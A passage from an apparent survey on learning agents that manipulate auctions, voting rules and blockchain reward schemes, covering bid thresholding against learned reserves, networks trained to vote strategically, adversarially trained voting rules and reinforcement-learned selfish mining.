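The bidder loses money on some low-value items. Suppose the rival bids 0.2. If the item is worth 0.1 to the bidder, the bidder wins and pays the reserve of 0.25. If it is worth 0.8, the bidder pays 0.25 instead of 0.50. In the uniform example, payments for items worth less than 0.5 average 0.047 per auction, and the savings on more valuable items also average 0.047, so the seller earns as much from this bidder as before. The bidder gains the value of the extra items it wins, (ln 2 − 0.5)/4 or about 0.048 per auction, which raises its profit by 57%, from 0.083 to 0.132. The rival's profit doesn't change, since the gain comes from items that would otherwise have gone unsold.

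A bidder who knows the rival's bidding strategy can earn more by applying the formula to all values below about 0.8, which lowers the reserve to 0.16. This bidder overbids on the items they value least, underbids on those they value moderately, and earns 0.147.

### Why gradient search failed, and how a smoother objective fixed it

The thresholding formula was derived for lazy auctions, and other formats each need their own analysis. A program that finds β by gradient search could handle any format, but the reserve can jump after a tiny change in the bids. Suppose a bidder bids 0.25 half the time and 0.49 the other half. The seller earns 0.25 on average with a reserve of 0.25, which both bids meet, and 0.245 with a reserve of 0.49, so the seller chooses 0.25. If the higher bid rises to 0.51, a reserve of 0.51 earns the seller 0.255 on average, so the seller chooses 0.51 instead.

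Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet had this problem when they first tried to build β from straight-line segments. With two bidders and uniform values, profit climbed to about 0.12 in the first 100 steps and then became unstable. For one set of bids the search produced, two reserves were equally good for the seller. Under one, the seller accepted bids on items worth 0.18 or more, and the bidder's profit was 0.14. Under the other, the seller accepted bids only on items worth 0.58 or more, and the bidder's profit was 0.09. Such ties are hard to avoid because a good strategy leaves the seller nearly indifferent between a low reserve and a high one.

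They solved this by no longer calculating the reserve during training. The original objective counts a value only if its bid clears the seller's best reserve, which depends on all the bids together. The relaxed objective counts a value whenever its own bid has a virtual value of at least zero, so a small change in one bid has only a local effect. The two objectives can differ for a poor strategy, but they match at the optimum. If some bids had negative virtual values, the bidder could replace them with thresholded bids and do at least as well. So at the optimum the seller has no reason to refuse any bid, and both objectives count every value.

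The network that learned β had a single layer of 200 units. The program replaced the yes-or-no test on virtual values with a steep but smooth curve, so that the objective had a slope everywhere. Its gradient search uses full information about the seller's rule and the distribution of the rivals' highest bid. For the final evaluation, the researchers returned to an explicit reserve, which they set conservatively at the highest bid whose virtual value was negative.

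The next table compares the learned strategy with the known ones in the lazy auction, for uniform values and honest rivals.

| Profit per auction | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 4 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bidding | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Halving every bid | 0.094 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Thresholding below 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Learned by the network | 0.141 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| Best thresholded strategy | 0.147 | 0.079 | 0.049 |

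With two bidders, the network achieved about nine-tenths of the gain available from the best thresholded strategy. Nedelec and colleagues noted in 2018 that more elaborate strategies earn even more, but only if the seller searches all possible reserve prices instead of adjusting the current one a little at a time. The network's gain of 0.058 over honest bidding is therefore a lower bound on the incentive-compatibility gap.

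### Other auction formats

The network's gains were larger in most of the other formats. In the experiments below, each bidder's value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so low values are common and very high ones are rare. The monopoly price is 1. A bidder who bids honestly in a revenue-maximizing auction earns 0.30 with two bidders, 0.24 with three and 0.21 with four.

| Format | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 4 bidders |
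|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy second-price | 0.45 (+50%) | 0.31 (+29%) | 0.24 (+14%) |
| Eager second-price | 0.52 (+73%) | 0.33 (+37%) | 0.25 (+19%) |
| Boosted second-price | 0.48 (+60%) | 0.41 (+71%) | 0.32 (+52%) |
| Myerson | 0.64 (+113%) | 0.45 (+87%) | 0.35 (+67%) |

The Myerson auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is not negative. The boosted auction approximates this by multiplying each bid by a factor estimated from that bidder's past bids. Both use a bidder's history to decide who wins as well as what the winner pays, which gives a strategic bidder more to exploit. With two bidders, the strategic bidder's 0.64 is more than the 0.50 an honest bidder would earn with no reserves. The seller's rules exclude the honest rival whenever the rival's value is below 1, and the strategic bidder can then win unopposed.

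For uniform values, Nedelec and colleagues derived the best strategy against a Myerson auction by hand and compared the network with it. With one honest rival, the best strategy is to bid almost nothing, for instance between 0.005 and 0.01 depending on the item's value. The seller infers that every item is nearly worthless to this bidder and sets a reserve of 0.005. Under that distribution, the tiny bids have virtual values just above zero, while an honest rival with a value below 0.5 has a negative virtual value. The strategic bidder therefore wins half the auctions and pays almost nothing. The items are worth 0.5 on average, so its profit is about 0.25, three times what it would earn by bidding honestly. The seller's revenue drops from 0.417 to about 0.25. The network reached a profit of 0.246, and with three and four bidders it also came within about 2% of the optimum.

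The network did worse in the eager auction. With two bidders and uniform values, its learned strategy earned 0.126 ± 0.01. The 2018 paper proves that when bidders have the same value distribution, thresholding gains at least as much in an eager auction as in a lazy one. Thresholding should therefore earn at least 0.132 here, and working through the example gives 0.146. The network had succeeded against the Myerson auction, where the answer was known, but here it missed a better strategy that its designers had already published.

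Gains in the lazy and eager auctions also shrink quickly as bidders are added, because the price then depends more on competing bids and less on the reserve. Paes Leme and his co-authors cite a dataset in which the median advertising auction had six bidders, more than in any of these experiments.

### Learning without knowing the seller's algorithm

Real exchanges rarely publish how they set their prices, so Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, had the bidder learn by trial and error. In the simplest version, the bidder multiplies every value by a number λ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ. The seller trains an auction on the resulting bids, and the bidder records the profit. REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, then moves μ towards the multipliers that earned more. The spread of the distribution stays fixed,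 so the bidder keeps experimenting and can adapt if the seller changes its algorithm. The reported profits are averages over these experiments, so they include any profit lost to experimenting.

For a single item, the seller used MyersonNet, a network that learns a truthful auction from the bids it receives. With two bidders and uniform values, a bidder who multiplied its bids by a learned number raised its profit from 0.083 to 0.169. A more flexible strategy with three learned parameters, modelled on thresholding, raised it to 0.181. The seller also earned more revenue against this strategy (0.368) than against the single multiplier (0.304), though less than when the bidder was honest (0.417). The profit of 0.181 is well below the 0.246 that the 2019 network earned with full knowledge of a Myerson seller. Some of the shortfall comes from the constant experimenting and some from the restricted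 choice of strategies, so it's hard to say how much comes from lacking that knowledge.

The same method worked against a seller who used RegretNet, the network that learns to sell several items while keeping the gains from misreporting small. For two items with uniform values, the strategic bidder's profit rose from 0.149 to 0.306 with two bidders, which the paper reports as a 108% gain, and from 0.096 to 0.148, or 54%, with three. (The paper's introduction gives the 54% figure for two bidders, but its results table and the discussion of that table give it for three.) Revenue fell by 21% with two bidders and by 4.7% with three. With exponential values, the bidder's gains were only 13% and 18%.

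RegretNet's penalty on misreporting does not prevent this strategy, because the bidder profits by changing the data from which the seller learns the auction. MyersonNet was also vulnerable to it, even though it is exactly truthful once trained.

Learning this way takes a lot of data. A run against RegretNet took 150 rounds, with 12 sampled strategies in each, and the researchers retrained the seller's network after every third round. A bidder in a real market would have to wait for the seller to update 50 times and notice when each update had finished. Nedelec and colleagues left the problem of noticing updates for later work. They tried only simple multipliers in auctions with several items, because training a network to choose the bids would have slowed the procedure further.

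Distorting bids can also cost the bidder money while the seller is still collecting data. The 2021 paper suggests adding this cost to the objective, weighted by the length of the collection phase. In the uniform two-bidder example, if the seller collects bids in a second-price auction without a reserve, thresholding costs the bidder about 0.004 per auction, then earns it an extra 0.048 per auction once the reserve is in place. The bidder gains overall unless the seller spends more than about 12 times as long collecting bids as using them.

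### What happens when rivals and sellers respond

So far, the rivals have been honest. If every bidder instead uses a thresholded strategy and all have the same value distribution, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all use the same strategy and none would gain by switching to another thresholded one. Nedelec and colleagues explain in their survey that profits and revenue there are the same as in a second-price auction with no reserve, so the seller gains nothing by learning one. For two bidders with uniform values, each bidder's profit is 0.167 instead of 0.083, and the seller earns 1/3 instead of 0.417. *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (2022) gives the same 1/3 figure for an auction without a reserve.

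In *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?*, Tang and Zeng (2016) model bidders who each commit to a fake value distribution and bid as if their values came from it. In this model, the Myerson auction becomes strategically equivalent to a first-price auction, and a plain second-price auction earns at least as much revenue as several formats with reserve prices.

Sellers can try to remove the incentive by setting each bidder's reserve from other people's bids, so that bidders can't lower their own reserves by changing their bids. This works well only if the others have similar values. Suppose one large advertiser's values are uniform between 0 and 2, and everyone else's are uniform between 0 and 1. A reserve based on the others' bids would be 0.5, but the best reserve for the large advertiser is 1. If no rival bid, the seller would earn an average of 0.375 from this advertiser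 with the lower reserve, instead of 0.5 with the higher one. Yet sellers most need a reserve when one bidder is dominant, since competition won't raise the price. In a large field experiment at Yahoo, Ostrovsky and Schwarz used a cruder safeguard, ignoring the highest bid in each auction when they estimated values. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh point out that the experimenters did not analyse how this affected bidders' incentives.

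Kanoria and Nazerzadeh designed a rule for a seller who doesn't know whether an item is a high-value or low-value type. The reserve starts at one level and rises permanently as soon as anyone bids above a threshold. Hiding a high value helps a bidder only if no rival triggers the increase, so with enough competition truthful bidding is close to optimal. In their examples, the rule earned up to 23% more than the best constant reserve. It relies on all bidders drawing their values from the same distribution. They proved that if the seller already knows that distribution, and it satisfies a standard regularity condition, changing the reserve over time brings no benefit.

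Another approach relies on impatient bidders. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) assumes that each bidder has a fixed value and discounts future profits, so that a profit one round later is worth only γ times as much. The seller deals with one bidder at a time and keeps the others out by setting them reserves too high to accept. For example, if γ is 0.9 and no item is worth more than 1, a bidder's future profits are together worth at most 10, so no bidder would pay a reserve of 10 to influence later prices. When the remaining bidder refuses a price, the seller repeats it for several rounds as a penalty. Compared with charging the highest value every time, the seller's total loss over T rounds grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log log T.

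The result depends on the assumption that buyers are impatient. If a single buyer doesn't discount the future at all, any pricing algorithm can lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Drutsa defends the assumption by arguing that advertisers want their goods sooner than sellers need their revenue. The Criteo researchers reply that it makes buyers and sellers artificially different. Their objection seems strong for companies that bid billions of times a day, since even a firm that discounts heavily from year to year hardly discounts at all from one auction to the next.

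In a large market, a seller can also pool bids from so many participants that no single bidder has much effect on the reserve. Some sellers pool bids across different kinds of advertising space for the same reason, but the resulting reserve may not suit any one kind well. With pooling, the seller also gives up the personalised reserves that made past bids valuable.

The 2021 paper proposes that sellers count a learning algorithm as robust if strategic bidding can reduce its revenue by no more than a small amount ε. Such an algorithm would protect the seller, but bidders could still gain by bidding untruthfully. In the lazy auction, for example, thresholding raises the bidder's profit by 57% and leaves revenue unchanged.

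A seller can also exploit a bidder's learning algorithm. According to earlier work described in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), a seller who knows which common no-regret algorithm a bidder uses can change the auction format over time until the bidder makes no profit. The seller can adjust only the reserve prices in repeated first-price auctions and still earn more per round than Myerson's optimal auction would bring in. Some learning rules resist this exploitation, including a form of online gradient descent, which after each auction moves the bidding strategy a small step in the direction that would have raised the bidder's profit.

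## Networks trained to vote strategically

Under the Borda voting method, a ballot gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose three voters rank candidates A, B and C. One submits B > C > A and another submits A > B > C. The third also prefers A to B and B to C, and values a win by A at 1, by B at 0.6 and by C at 0. If the third voter votes honestly, A and B tie on 4 points and C gets 1. A coin toss between A and B is worth 0.8 to this voter. If the voter submits A > C > B instead, A still gets 4 points but B drops to 3, so A wins outright, which is worth 1.

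The same misreport can backfire. If the other two ballots were C > B > A and B > C > A, an honest third ballot would elect B, and ranking B last would elect C, leaving the voter 0.6 worse off. So a voter who wants to exploit Borda has to know something about the other ballots. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a voter can sometimes benefit from a misreport under any reasonable voting method, but not that the voter could recognise these opportunities. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) studied how hard they are to recognise by training more than 100,000 neural networks to fill in the ballot of a single strategic voter.

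### A strategic voter with a poll

The elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. A network cast one voter's ballot, and all the other voters were honest. The network received how much its own voter valued each candidate and one kind of information about the electorate, much like the result of an opinion poll. The most detailed kind was a table of *margins*. The margin of X over Y is the number of voters who rank X above Y minus the number who rank Y above X. Other networks received only the order of the margins by size, or only which candidate of each pair was ahead. Others received the number of first places for each candidate, or just the order of those numbers. The least detailed kind gave only the winner of an honest vote.

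Holliday and colleagues generated voters in three ways. In the uniform model, every voter's value for every candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points scattered on a plane, and voters prefer candidates closer to them. In the Mallows model, the ballots cluster around a common ranking.

The training was supervised learning. For each election, a program tried every possible ballot, 720 of them with six candidates, and marked the ones that gave the strategic voter the highest expected value. The network then had to pick a marked ballot without seeing the other votes. It assigned a probability to each possible ballot, and training reduced

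loss = (1 − p)²

where p is the total probability on the marked ballots. The networks were multi-layer perceptrons, the plainest kind, in 26 sizes. Covering every combination of voting method, poll, electorate and network size takes 29,952 networks for each model of preferences. On average, each trained on about 600 batches of 512 elections.

To score a trained network, Holliday and colleagues took its most probable ballot and calculated

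profitability = (value of the result − value of the result under honesty) / (value of the favourite − value of the least favourite)

The misreport in the opening example has a profitability of 0.2, and the one that backfires has −0.6. The researchers averaged profitability over at least 4,096 new elections for each network, and usually many more. For comparison, they calculated the average for an ideal manipulator, who knows every ballot and always submits a best reply. That average is an honest voter's ex-post regret, scaled to the range of the voter's values. In the learned auctions, researchers could only search for this quantity. Here the program tries every ballot, so the figure is exact apart from a small sampling error, and comparing a network's average with it shows how much the network missed.

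### Which methods were easy to exploit

The experiment covered eight voting methods. When a *Condorcet winner* exists, meaning a candidate with a positive margin over every other, five of the methods always elect that candidate. The other three, Plurality, Instant Runoff and Borda, may not.

| Method | Who wins | Do the margins determine the winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | No |
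| Instant Runoff | The survivor after repeatedly removing the candidate with the fewest first places | No |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points | Yes |
| Black's | The Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | Yes |
| Nanson | The survivor after repeatedly removing everyone with a below-average Borda score | Yes |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest | Yes |
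| Split Cycle | Whoever is unbeaten once the narrowest win in each cycle is ignored | Yes |
| Stable Voting | A Split Cycle winner, with a further procedure if there are several | Yes |

The last three can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, for example when majorities form a cycle. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 5, Minimax elects B, whose only defeat is by 1. Split Cycle ignores that defeat and also elects B. With more candidates, the two methods can disagree. Holliday and Pacuit had themselves proposed Split Cycle and Stable Voting.

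Borda was easy to exploit, and small networks learned to profit from it. Its inventor had described it as "intended for only honest men". Manipulating Stable Voting required larger networks and gained less. Black's method was also vulnerable, since it uses Borda whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality was highly manipulable too.

Under Instant Runoff, an ideal manipulator gained more than under some of the other methods, but networks with limited information gained little. A network that knew only who would win an honest vote still achieved between 30% and 40% of the ideal gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the same information gave almost no advantage, and some networks that used it did worse than an honest voter.

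Minimax and Split Cycle resisted manipulation best overall. Under the uniform and Mallows models, networks given the margins, or only who beats whom, gained about as little from these two methods as from Instant Runoff. The gains from Minimax and Split Cycle were a larger share of the ideal gain, because an ideal manipulator has less to gain from them than from Instant Runoff. Under the spatial model, even the best networks did not profit from Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson.

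Knowing which candidate wins each head-to-head contest was enough for a large network to profit from strategic voting under all eight methods, in both the uniform and Mallows models. The exact margins added little, except under Borda and Black's. First-place counts were far less useful. With six candidates, they helped under Plurality but hardly at all under the other methods. A committee that does not elect by Plurality would therefore give a strategic member much less useful information by publishing only first-place counts before its final vote than by publishing every head-to-head result.

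Manipulability also depended on whether the number of voters was odd or even. With 6 candidates, Stable Voting was barely manipulable by a single voter when there were 11 voters, but more so when there were 10. Only an even number of voters can split evenly between two candidates, giving a margin of zero. Stable Voting resolves many of the resulting near-ties that Minimax would leave as ties, which gives a single voter more influence. The way Instant Runoff handled ties for last place also changed how manipulable it was, at least with three candidates and an even number of voters.

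The ideal manipulator gained more as the number of candidates grew. The networks' gains also rose at first, up to four or five candidates for most methods, but their share of the ideal gain was smaller with six candidates than with three.

### Whether "hard to learn" means "resistant"

Computer scientists have long hoped that voters would not manipulate a voting method if doing so were computationally hard. The usual measure of this hardness is worst-case complexity. Under Nanson, deciding whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected is NP-hard if the number of candidates is unlimited. The networks still learned to profit from manipulating Nanson under two of the three models of preferences. The two results are compatible because, with six candidates, anyone who knows the other votes can try all 720 ballots.

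Holliday and colleagues propose learnability as another measure of a voting method's resistance to manipulation. They count a method as resistant if only large networks, or none, learn to manipulate it profitably. They argue that what is hard for networks to learn may also be hard for people, and that people may use a network to help them vote anyway. The measure also accounts for what a voter knows, unlike complexity results that assume a fully informed voter.

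But a network can fail for lack of information or for lack of skill, and the results don't separate the two. For six of the eight methods, the table of margins contains everything a manipulator needs. With n voters and m candidates,

Borda score = [n(m − 1) + the sum of the candidate's margins] / 2

In the opening example, an honest vote puts A ahead of B by 1 and ahead of C by 1, so A's score is (3 × 2 + 2)/2 = 4. The voter can subtract their honest ballot from the margins, add any other ballot and work out who would win. The same calculation works for every method marked "yes" in the table above. A short program that did this for each possible ballot would match the ideal manipulator exactly.

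The networks that saw the margins and still gained nothing from Minimax under the spatial model therefore had enough information, but failed to learn a calculation that a voter could do on a laptop. Minimax resists manipulation in this model because most elections have a Condorcet winner, which makes opportunities rare, as Holliday and colleagues also suspect. Against Instant Runoff, the networks did lack information, because the margins don't determine the order of elimination and first-place counts cover only the first round. This is probably the main reason the networks came closer to the ideal manipulator against Minimax and Split Cycle than against Instant Runoff.

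The training target is a second source of failure. The loss rewards a network for picking the best ballot, regardless of how much utility a wrong ballot loses. Take the voter from the opening example, who now knows only that B would win an honest vote. If both other voters submit B > A > C, ranking B last produces a tie between A and B and gains 0.2. If they submit C > B > A and B > C > A, ranking B last elects C and loses 0.6. Suppose the first case arises 70% of the time and the second 30%. Ranking B last is then usually the best ballot, so a well-trained network chooses it, and its average profit is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04. An honest voter's profit is always 0. Networks that scored below zero therefore did worse than honest voting, which requires no information about the other voters, and a target of this kind may be why. Reinforcement learning would train on the profit itself.

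The type of network may also matter. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, trained several types to reproduce the winners under standard voting methods. In elections with 75 voters, a graph neural network, which treats voters and candidates as linked points, named the Borda winner every time, even with 15 candidates. A DeepSets network, which adds up a learned summary of each ballot, named the winner 41% of the time with only 10 candidates. If Borda is easy for one type of network and hard for another, difficulty for perceptrons is weak evidence of difficulty in general. However, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, compared perceptrons with two other types and found that all three learned voting methods about equally well.

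Hornischer and Terzopoulou also describe an earlier experiment in which perceptrons drifted towards Borda whatever method they were meant to learn. After training on Plurality elections with three candidates and seven voters, a network's output matched Plurality 86% of the time and Borda 95%. This bias might make Borda look easier to exploit than it would be for another kind of learner, but the ideal manipulator's results do not depend on any network. Researchers have also begun to test language models as voters, for instance in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026).

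The ranking of methods may also change when voters act together. A *coalitional manipulation* is a joint misreport by a group of voters that gives them a winner they prefer. According to *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), Instant Runoff has consistently resisted coalitions better than other classical methods, both in random elections and in experimental data. The paper explains this with a model in which one ranking is more likely than the others by an amount θ, and the others are equally likely. Vulnerability changes abruptly at a critical value of θ, which depends on the voting method and the number of candidates. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) uses the same model to rank other methods, partly because moving a candidate up a ballot can make that candidate lose under Instant Runoff.

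These studies count how many elections some coalition could manipulate, while Holliday and colleagues measure how much one voter gains on average, so the findings don't contradict each other. But a low average gain for a lone voter is weak evidence that a party couldn't gain by coordinating its supporters. Coordination is the main concern in an election with thousands of voters, because one ballot almost never changes the result.

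Labelling every ballot becomes impractical beyond six candidates, because seven candidates can be ranked in 5,040 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million. Holliday and colleagues planned to avoid this limit with reinforcement learning, which needs to try only some of the ballots, but they do not appear to have published such a study as of December 2026.

### When every voter learns

In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) used deep reinforcement learning in elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. Voters elect a committee, and each ballot lists the candidates the voter approves of, so 20 candidates allow more than a million possible ballots. All the voters learn at the same time, each from the value of the committee that wins.

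The agents consistently found a profitable misreport when voters knew one another's preferences and the researchers had chosen elections where one existed. They often withheld approval from their favourite candidate. This makes sense under voting methods that try to represent everyone, because a voter whose favourite already has a seat has less say over the remaining ones. Under sequential proportional approval voting, for example, a ballot counts half once one of its approved candidates has won. Suppose two seats are open and ties go to the earlier letter. Three voters approve only A, one approves only C, and a fifth likes A best and B second. If the fifth voter approves A and B, A takes the first seat, and C then beats B by 1 to 0.5. If the fifth voter approves only B, A still wins the first seat, and B then ties with C and takes the second.

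When preferences were private, the agents stopped using such tricks and approved their top few candidates, with a cutoff that depended on the voting method and committee size. Bürgermeister and colleagues count this as truthful, since no voter approves a candidate while leaving out one they like better. They report that no voter could gain more than 0.05 by switching strategy. This limit is looser than it sounds, because each voter's values add up to 1. With 20 candidates, the average value is 0.05, so a gain of that size is like getting one more average candidate onto the committee.

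The learned cutoffs were often too low to maximize total welfare. Requiring each voter to approve at least 40% as many candidates as there were seats, rounded down, raised total welfare in about half of 576 experiments and lowered it in 3%.

Earlier work applied reinforcement learning to repeated elections. In *iterative voting*, the same people vote on the same question repeatedly and can change their ballots after seeing each result. Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), in *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, simulated repeated Plurality elections among learning voters. According to Liekah (2023), in *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, all voters in this set-up choose at the same time and see only the previous round's winner. Each voter is a *multi-armed bandit* learner, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each possible vote and usually picks the vote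 with the highest estimate.

Networks trained to vote strategically can learn to abandon a favourite candidate who has no chance of winning. Suppose four voters rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and two rank C > B > A. Under honest Plurality voting, A wins with four votes, although five of the nine voters prefer B to A and seven prefer B to C. If both C supporters switch to B, B wins by five votes to four. If only one switches, A and B tie, and A wins if ties are broken alphabetically. A learner who experiments alone would see no benefit, so both have to try B in the same round to discover the gain.

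*Can AI and Democracy Be Reconciled?* (Grandi, 2024) reports simulations with nine voters and seven candidates in which the learners needed 50 to 100 rounds to elect Condorcet winners as often as an honest Borda vote does. People may also benefit from repetition. In an experiment Grandi reports, 147 participants voted repeatedly on several questions at once, and welfare rose significantly in four of five sets of preferences.

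Liekah simulated learning voters in that kind of election, where honest voting can produce very bad outcomes. In one example, three voters answer three yes-or-no questions. Each wants a different pair of proposals to pass and the third to fail. Every proposal has two supporters, so an honest majority vote passes all three, which is every voter's least preferred outcome. Average satisfaction is then 0 on a scale from 0 to 7, while passing only the first and third proposals would give 6. Liekah's learners made better collective decisions with practice.

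These studies of repeated voting show that strategic voting can help a group, which a measure of manipulability alone would not reveal. They measure the quality of the winner rather than the gain from a deviation, so they do not estimate the incentive-compatibility gap.

### Training a voting rule against strategic voters

A designer can also let the voting rule learn. Li and colleagues trained two networks against each other. The first is the voting rule. It takes every voter's scores for the candidates and gives each candidate c a probability p(c) of winning. The second is the strategy network, which turns a voter's true values into the scores that the voter submits. The rule and a strategic voter i have different goals:

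the rule maximises Σ p(c) W(c), and voter i maximises Σ p(c) uᵢ(c)

Here uᵢ(c) is the voter's true value for candidate c, and W(c) is the candidate's value to society. Li and colleagues tried three definitions of W: the sum of all voters' values, their product, and the value to the least satisfied voter. The third has the weakness that one voter can make a candidate lose by reporting a low value for it. Suppose a voter values X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while everyone else values X at 0.3 and Y at 0.5. An honest vote elects Y, whose lowest value is 0.5. If the voter reports 0 for Y, Y's lowest value drops to 0 and X wins.

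Like the misreport searches for learned auctions, the strategy network trains by gradient search and can differentiate through the voting rule. On average, 20% of voters cast ballots chosen by the network, and the rest voted honestly. Li and colleagues gave strategic voters one of three kinds of information: only their own values, the values of the whole electorate, or the result that honest voting would produce.

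Strategic voting lowered welfare under all three definitions of welfare. Li and colleagues tested whether training a rule against strategic voting helped. They fixed the trained rule and trained a new strategy network to exploit it, then did the same with a rule trained only on honest ballots. When strategic voters knew only their own values, the adversarially trained rule produced higher welfare in every setting. When they knew everyone's values, it was resilient in six of nine combinations of dataset and welfare definition. When they knew the result of honest voting, the fixed rule remained exploitable, and welfare stayed high only if the rule could keep adapting.

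The six successes are less reassuring than they look. A voter who knows everyone's true values could in principle use the rule to calculate the honest result, and then do whatever a voter who was told that result could do. If a network that is told the result can exploit the rule but a network given only the values cannot, the latter has probably failed to learn the calculation. The test with private values was also weak, because the strategy network had only 13,729 parameters and the new one searched in the same way as the one the rule had trained against. RegretFormer, the learned auction with the large hidden regret, had also looked safe until You and colleagues changed the search. Li and colleagues did not compare their strategic voters with an ideal manipulator, and they judged resilience mainly by welfare, which can stay high even if individual voters profit from misreporting.

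*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that deep learning does not escape the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Designers can still measure how often attacks succeed, such as those by coalitions of limited size, and accept some loss of welfare to make successful attacks rarer.

Letting the rule adapt after each election was the remedy that worked against the best-informed voters, but it would be harder in practice. In the experiments, the rule learned from the voters' true values, which a real organiser never sees. Retraining the rule on submitted ballots would give voters a new reason to distort them, just as bidders have a reason to distort their bids when sellers use past bids to calculate reserve prices.

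## Reinforcement learning against the reward rules of blockchains

Unlike a strategic voter, who casts a single ballot, the participants who run a blockchain decide again each time a block appears, and a move that loses money now may pay off several blocks later. Reinforcement learning suits such problems, and Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built a general system for them in *SquirRL*. For some blockchains, researchers can calculate the optimal strategy exactly and measure how far a learned strategy falls short of it.

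### How selfish mining works

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions with no central authority. In Bitcoin, participants called miners gather transactions into blocks and compete to solve a computational puzzle. The winner adds its block to the chain and collects a fixed reward plus the transaction fees. A miner with a share α of the computing power finds a share α of the blocks. If two miners extend the same block, the chain splits, and everyone is supposed to follow the longest branch. Blocks on abandoned branches are void and earn nothing.

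Miners have no private value to report, so honesty means following the protocol: work on the longest chain and publish each block at once. If everyone does so, a miner with 40% of the computing power earns 40% of the rewards. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed in 2014 that a large miner can earn more by *selfish mining*:

1. The miner finds a block, keeps it secret and starts work on the next one, while everyone else is still trying to extend the old chain.
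2. If the others find a block before the miner finds a second, the miner immediately publishes the secret one. The two branches are now equally long, and a share γ of the other miners works on the selfish miner's branch. The next block decides which branch survives.
3. If the miner finds a second block first, it has a lead of two and keeps building in secret.
4. When the others have cut the lead to one, the miner publishes its whole branch. This is longer than the public branch, so the others' blocks become void.

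If α is 0.4 and γ is 0, the selfish miner finds 400 of every 1,000 blocks and gets about 341 of them into the final chain. The other miners find 600 and keep only about 364. Both sides lose blocks, but the other miners lose a larger fraction of theirs, so the selfish miner's share of the rewards rises from 40% to 48.4%.

At first this is a loss, because honest mining would have earned 400 rewards in the same time. But every 2,016 blocks, Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes. Void blocks slow the chain down, so the puzzle becomes easier, and the miner then earns about 484 rewards in the time that honest mining would earn 400. Hou and colleagues derive the average income over n adjustment periods:

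rewards per ten minutes = B / (B + O + V/n)

In each period, B is the number of the miner's blocks in the chain, O is the number of other miners' blocks in the chain, and V is the number of void blocks. In the example, the formula gives 341/(705 + 295/n), which is 0.341 for n = 1 and 0.4 for n = 2. The miner therefore breaks even after two periods, or about five weeks.

Eyal and Sirer's selfish mining strategy is profitable when the miner's share of the total mining power, α, is more than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), where γ is the share of the other miners' power that follows the selfish miner in a tie. The threshold is a third if γ is 0 and 25% if γ is a half. Their strategy is not optimal, so the true threshold can be lower. Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain*, report that an exact calculation in 2016 reduced the 25% figure to 23.2%.

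### From a protocol to a decision process

SquirRL requires the designer to write a simulator of the blockchain, choose how many miners are strategic, and choose a learning algorithm. With one strategic miner, the result is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action. For Bitcoin, the state has three parts: the length of the agent's secret branch, the length of the public branch since the two split, and a marker that shows whether a tie is possible or already under way. The agent chooses among four actions:

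- *adopt*: give up the secret branch and work on the public one
- *override*: publish just enough secret blocks to overtake the public branch
- *match*: publish just enough to tie with a block that someone else is publishing
- *wait*: keep mining and publish nothing

Other protocols need larger states. Ethereum, which also relied on mining at the time, paid a partial reward for some void blocks, known as uncles. The agent must therefore track which of the last six positions have an unclaimed uncle and who mined it. With at most 20 hidden blocks, there are about 291,600 states.

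The agent's goal, its share of all rewards, is a ratio, and standard methods maximise sums. The exact solver for Bitcoin gets around this by guessing a share ρ and paying the miner

(1 − ρ) × own blocks − ρ × others' blocks

If the best strategy earns a positive average under this rule, the miner can achieve a share above the guess ρ, so the solver raises ρ. If the average is negative, the solver lowers ρ. It repeats this until it finds the share at which the best average is zero. SquirRL builds on the same procedure but replaces the solver with a neural network.

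Hou and colleagues trained a single strategic miner with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. For several miners, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that was more stable when opponents were also learning. In one Bitcoin test with a single strategic miner, deep Q-learning needed about 100,000 steps and PPO needed roughly ten times as many.

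### How close the agent came to known answers

In Bitcoin with constant computing power, SquirRL mined honestly when its share was below 25%, and above that its revenue was within 1% of the optimum. *Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar, 2020) puts the typical shortfall at 1–2%.

A 1% shortfall in revenue can be a large part of the gain from deviating. The next table uses exact optimal revenues that Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar calculated for γ = 0.

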